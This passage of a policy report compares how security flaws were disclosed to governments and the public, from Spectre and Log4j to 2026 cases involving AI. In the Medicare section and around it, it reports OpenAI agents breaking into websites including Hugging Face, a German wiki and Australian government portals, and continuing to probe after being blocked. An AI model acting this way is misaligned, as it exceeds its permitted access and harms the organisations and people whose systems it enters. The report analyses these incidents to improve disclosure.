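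4. On the agreed date, the companies release the fix and describe the flaw publicly.
5. Users install the fix, which can take a hospital or a power company months.

The researcher usually sets a deadline so that the company cannot put off fixing the flaw forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives companies 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US-funded team at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days.

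In July 2025 Project Zero added an early notice for everyone else. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the company, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Other users can't fix the flaw with this information, but they can plan for an urgent update.

Two measures show how well such a system treats outsiders. One is the delay between warning the first recipient and warning the last, normally the public. The other is whether the public warning lets people do anything to protect themselves.

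### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of processors that together affected most of the world's computers and phones. A malicious program could use them to read passwords and other data it should not have been able to see.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Google researchers tell the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Later in 2017 | Intel tells a small group of large customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba in China |
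| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, reports a serious flaw in Intel's processors |
| 3 January 2018 | The companies publish, six days before the agreed date, and the US government learns of the flaws |

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed later that month that Chinese companies had known before the US government. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the government's cybersecurity team earlier because nothing suggested hackers had used the flaws. The company said it had meant to brief officials before the agreed date, but the news broke first. Alibaba dismissed as speculation the idea that it had passed the information to Beijing, and no public evidence shows that it did.

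Intel had chosen to inform the companies it needed to test and distribute a fix, which is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to work. But this meant that how early a government was told depended on whether Intel needed its help, not on how much harm the flaws could do to its country.

The public learned of the flaws 216 days after the first report. Most people could then protect themselves, because the main suppliers had updates ready or nearly ready and the largest cloud companies had already repaired much of their own equipment. Smaller companies were less prepared. Joyent, an American cloud provider outside the group, had to start work when its larger competitors had been preparing for months. Because the group had also left out the CERT Coordination Center, its experts could not give good advice on the first day. They at first told people to replace their processors, which almost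 nobody could do, and soon changed the advice to installing updates.

### Log4j and China's reporting rule

Log4j is a free component that programmers use to record what their software does, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately told them about a very serious flaw. They began work on a fix, but a description of the flaw appeared online on 9 December, a day before they formally released the fix.

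The engineer had followed the normal practice of telling the maintainers first. But a Chinese regulation in effect since that September requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Chinese media reported in December that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Alibaba may not have broken the rule, since Log4j was Apache's product, but the suspension showed other Chinese companies that they risked punishment if they did not tell the ministry promptly.

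If Alibaba had reported within 48 hours, the Chinese government would have known by 26 November, 13 days before the public. A US review board worried in 2022 that the rule could give Beijing early knowledge of serious flaws that nobody had repaired. If other governments copied the rule, each would learn of more and more weaknesses in other countries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. It requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already using.

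The Chinese regulation also forbids anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese company that found a dangerous flaw in Kenyan hospital systems could therefore tell Beijing and the manufacturer but could not send the details to Kenya. An AI reporting law written the same way would add to the originator control described earlier, because the company could not warn the victim's government even if it wanted to.

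The public waited only 15 days, and people could act as soon as Apache released the update. Finding every program that contained Log4j was harder, since many organisations did not know they used it. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre helped by keeping a public list of affected products, which any government could consult without belonging to an information-sharing group.

### The Medicare breach

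In the Medicare case, Services Australia most needed the details because only it could repair the portal, but it was outside the group. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, through what Information Age describes as a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Since Services Australia was not informed, nobody could use the next 29 days of secrecy to prepare a fix.

Hashim pointed out that the company had at least one good opportunity to speak sooner. The table adds OpenAI's meetings with Australian officials and the government's later internal steps to the dates given earlier. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) is a source for the government's steps.

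| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and apparently does not mention the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 14 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, meets senior Australian officials and apparently does not mention it either |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the government's cybersecurity centre |
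| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19–20 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his office learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

The Australian side probably could not have raised the subject at the meeting on 14 September. Neither the Prime Minister's office nor the national cybersecurity coordinator knew about the breach, although the email had been in a government inbox for four days.

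There is no public evidence that Washington knew about the Australian breach before Canberra did. American officials did hear early about the July intrusion at Hugging Face. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Says AI Software Breached Security, Hacked Tech Firm* cites an anonymous source who said that OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before confirming its role on 21 July. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) confirms that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July. But OpenAI says it learned of the Australian breach only in August, so those briefings presumably did not cover it.

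After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said that the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar noted that OpenAI's reply had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The reply also didn't name any government agency that OpenAI had told about the Hugging Face incident, even though the White House had received a briefing, so OpenAI's failure to name an agency is weak evidence that it told nobody. The Trump administration may have known about the Australian case between 12 August and 10 September, but nobody has shown that it did.

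The European Commission had a stronger legal claim to information than either government. Fortune reports that the EU AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about another case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

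The public heard about the breach 14 days after Services Australia received the email and 43 days after OpenAI had documented it. Most of the 14-day delay is easy to defend, because Services Australia needed to confirm and repair the flaw, and an early announcement could have led others to try the same portal.

The public version gave other governments little information they could use. Albanese said that the agent had kept looking for another way in after the portal blocked it, and that there was no evidence it had reached anyone's medical details. This reassured Australians, who did not need to take any action, but it did not help officials in other countries who wanted to know what to look for in the logs of similar websites.

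OpenAI's direct messages to more than 100 organisations probably did more good, because each victim could receive the details of its own case privately. But the messages reached only the victims that OpenAI had found and thought worth telling. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also entered the websites of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was not serious enough to disclose because it looked like ordinary public access, but the institute might have disagreed.

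A general warning in August could have helped other organisations, because the activity seems to have continued. Hashim reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, published evidence on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into websites from as early as 6 March until at least 16 September. OpenAI could have told website operators what this traffic looked like without mentioning Australia or describing the flaw in the portal.

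### Who could use Mythos

With Claude Mythos, the secret was a tool for finding flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the preview version from public release in April 2026 because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Organisations in the repair programme described earlier could use it to fix their software before criminals had a similar model.

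This is coordinated disclosure on a much larger scale. The usual embargo covers one flaw and has a planned fix and an end date. The restriction on Mythos covered an ability that could reveal flaws in almost any program, so nobody could set a date by which every program would be safe.

The public record of which governments had access is incomplete. In April Anthropic was working with US federal agencies to arrange access, and congressional staff received a classified briefing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the preview that month. By June, however, US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), and access to Mythos was under negotiation. So even close allies could not count on getting or keeping access. China had none through Anthropic's programme, and nothing suggests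 that most poorer countries had any.

OpenAI opened its own restricted cyber models more widely. In the week of 22 April it began briefing members of the Five Eyes alliance so that they could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The company also hoped to reach smaller users such as local water utilities. By June it had partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. These partnerships extend beyond the Five Eyes, but only to other rich countries.

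Countries without access benefited indirectly. When a company inside the programme fixes a flaw in a web browser, people in Zambia receive the same update as people in the United States. Governments without access also learned from the public announcement that AI could now find serious flaws quickly, which gave them reason to install updates sooner and take old systems offline.

This does not protect software that only one country uses. A ministry may run a tax system or a patient register that a local contractor wrote twenty years ago, and no American company will look for flaws in it. The ministry's officials would need access to the model, or help from someone who had it.

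They may not have long to arrange this. On 22 June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in a standard test, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Less than three months after Anthropic announced the preview, a second company had a model about as good at this task. OpenAI also restricted its model, but as more developers catch up, it becomes less likely that all of them will restrict theirs. The delay for states without access has no agreed end, and it could last until an attacker gets a comparable model.

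### A warning about encryption without the finding

The most secretive case became public on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA, which both gathers intelligence and protects classified systems, did not name the encryption methods.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
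|---|---|
| Not public | AI companies tell the US government about the discoveries |
| Not public | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre hears from its US partner through classified channels |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on the standards meant to replace today's encryption |
| 2 December | US agencies publish their warning, and eight technology companies endorse the advice |
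| 3 December | The British centre confirms that the discovery is new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's paper |

The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it also said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British and Australian agencies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

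Acting "immediately" can make sense even when there is "no immediate threat", because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later if they find a way to break the encryption. The NSA gave this as a reason for haste in a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). A long embargo is therefore harmful even if no attacker can use the discovery yet, because people keep sending messages that someone may be storing.

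Outsiders can't measure the delay because neither government has published the date it learned of the discoveries. Britain clearly heard before the public did. The AI alert seems to have passed through an ordinary intelligence link between allies that already existed for other purposes. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, referred to the NSA questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. An ally can still make a warning more useful without revealing the secret, as Whitehouse did by clearing up the confusion with Anthropic's paper, something the NSA had not done the day before.

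The public did receive advice it could follow. Whitehouse told people to use reputable services and devices that update automatically, and said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods that the US government does not approve. It also urged them to make it easier to switch their systems from one method to another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That advice is sensible whichever method turns out to be weak.

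But an organisation with a thousand systems needs to know where to start. Michele Mosca, a cryptography researcher, proposed a simple rule. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the current encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break that encryption in *z* years. The data are at risk if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*.

A hospital that must protect its records for 10 years and needs four years to change its systems will put some of them at risk if *z* is less than 14. It can estimate *x* and *y* itself. The secret discovery presumably makes *z* smaller for some methods, but the hospital doesn't know which ones or by how much. If *z* has fallen from 30 years to 20, the hospital can follow its existing timetable, but if *z* has fallen to eight, some of the records it sends today are already at risk.

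Switching also carries risk. The warning surprised Schneier, a security expert, partly because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. Engineers can combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, but this adds overhead and does not suit every system. Someone who knew the secret finding could judge whether the overhead was worthwhile.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people without solid information are panicking, and that panic makes major upgrades expensive. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and to speak through NIST, the civilian standards agency, instead of the NSA. Outsiders would at least hear from experts with no intelligence agency to protect. The experts might still have to withhold the names of the weak methods, since a skilled attacker could learn a lot from a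 name alone.

The governments could probably have published a little more without naming anything, such as whether the discovery mainly threatens the secrecy of stored data or the digital signatures that prove a software update is genuine. A ministry would fix different systems first in each case. Even this detail would help attackers narrow their search, so only people who know the finding can say whether publishing it would be safe.

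### When delay protects people

The Mythos and encryption cases are still open, so their figures may change.

| Case | Delay before the public heard | Could outsiders act on the public version? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 216 days from the first private report | Mostly, by installing updates |
| Log4j | 15 days from the first private report | Yes, once they found the affected programs |
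| Medicare | 14 days from the email, 43 from OpenAI's own record | Hardly at all |
| Mythos | The public heard of the model in April, but most states have no date for access | Partly, by installing updates sooner |
| Encryption | Unknown, and the finding is still secret | Yes, but without knowing what to fix first |

The best evidence for delaying disclosure comes from Log4j, which shows that releasing details of a flaw early helps attackers. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs that someone had used the flaw on 1 December 2021, eight days before it became public, but it saw no mass attacks until after publication. For Spectre and Meltdown, no public evidence shows that anyone used the flaws during the 216 days of secrecy.

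The same two cases show why an embargo can't last too long. At least one attacker knew about the Log4j flaw before the software's users did. Several research teams independently found the Meltdown flaw within months of each other, and a hostile team could have found it too.

AI makes such rediscovery more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of independently finding a secret flaw on any given day. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁹⁰, or about 16%. If AI tools make discovery five times as likely, the daily chance is 1% and the 90-day chance rises to about 60%. The embargo would have to shrink to 18 days to bring the chance back to 16%. These figures are invented, but rivals of the company that built Mythos needed less than three months to match it, so a rule that was safe in 2017 may now be too slow. AI can also help engineers write fixes faster, but it is less help to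 a hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment.

Delay is also hard to justify when nobody is using the time. The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown let engineers prepare updates, and Services Australia used most of its two weeks to investigate and repair the portal. By contrast, OpenAI stayed silent for 29 days when the victim, which had better access to its own server, could also have been investigating. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the response and promises to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

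Project Zero can enforce its deadline because it is independent of most of the companies whose products it examines. If a company delays, the researchers publish anyway. When an AI developer keeps an incident secret, there is often no independent party who can do the same. In the encryption case, the companies had told a government, but that government controlled what everyone else could learn. Coordinated disclosure could protect outside states in such cases only if someone other than the developer and its government knew that the secret existed and had the right to publish a warning once the deadline passed.
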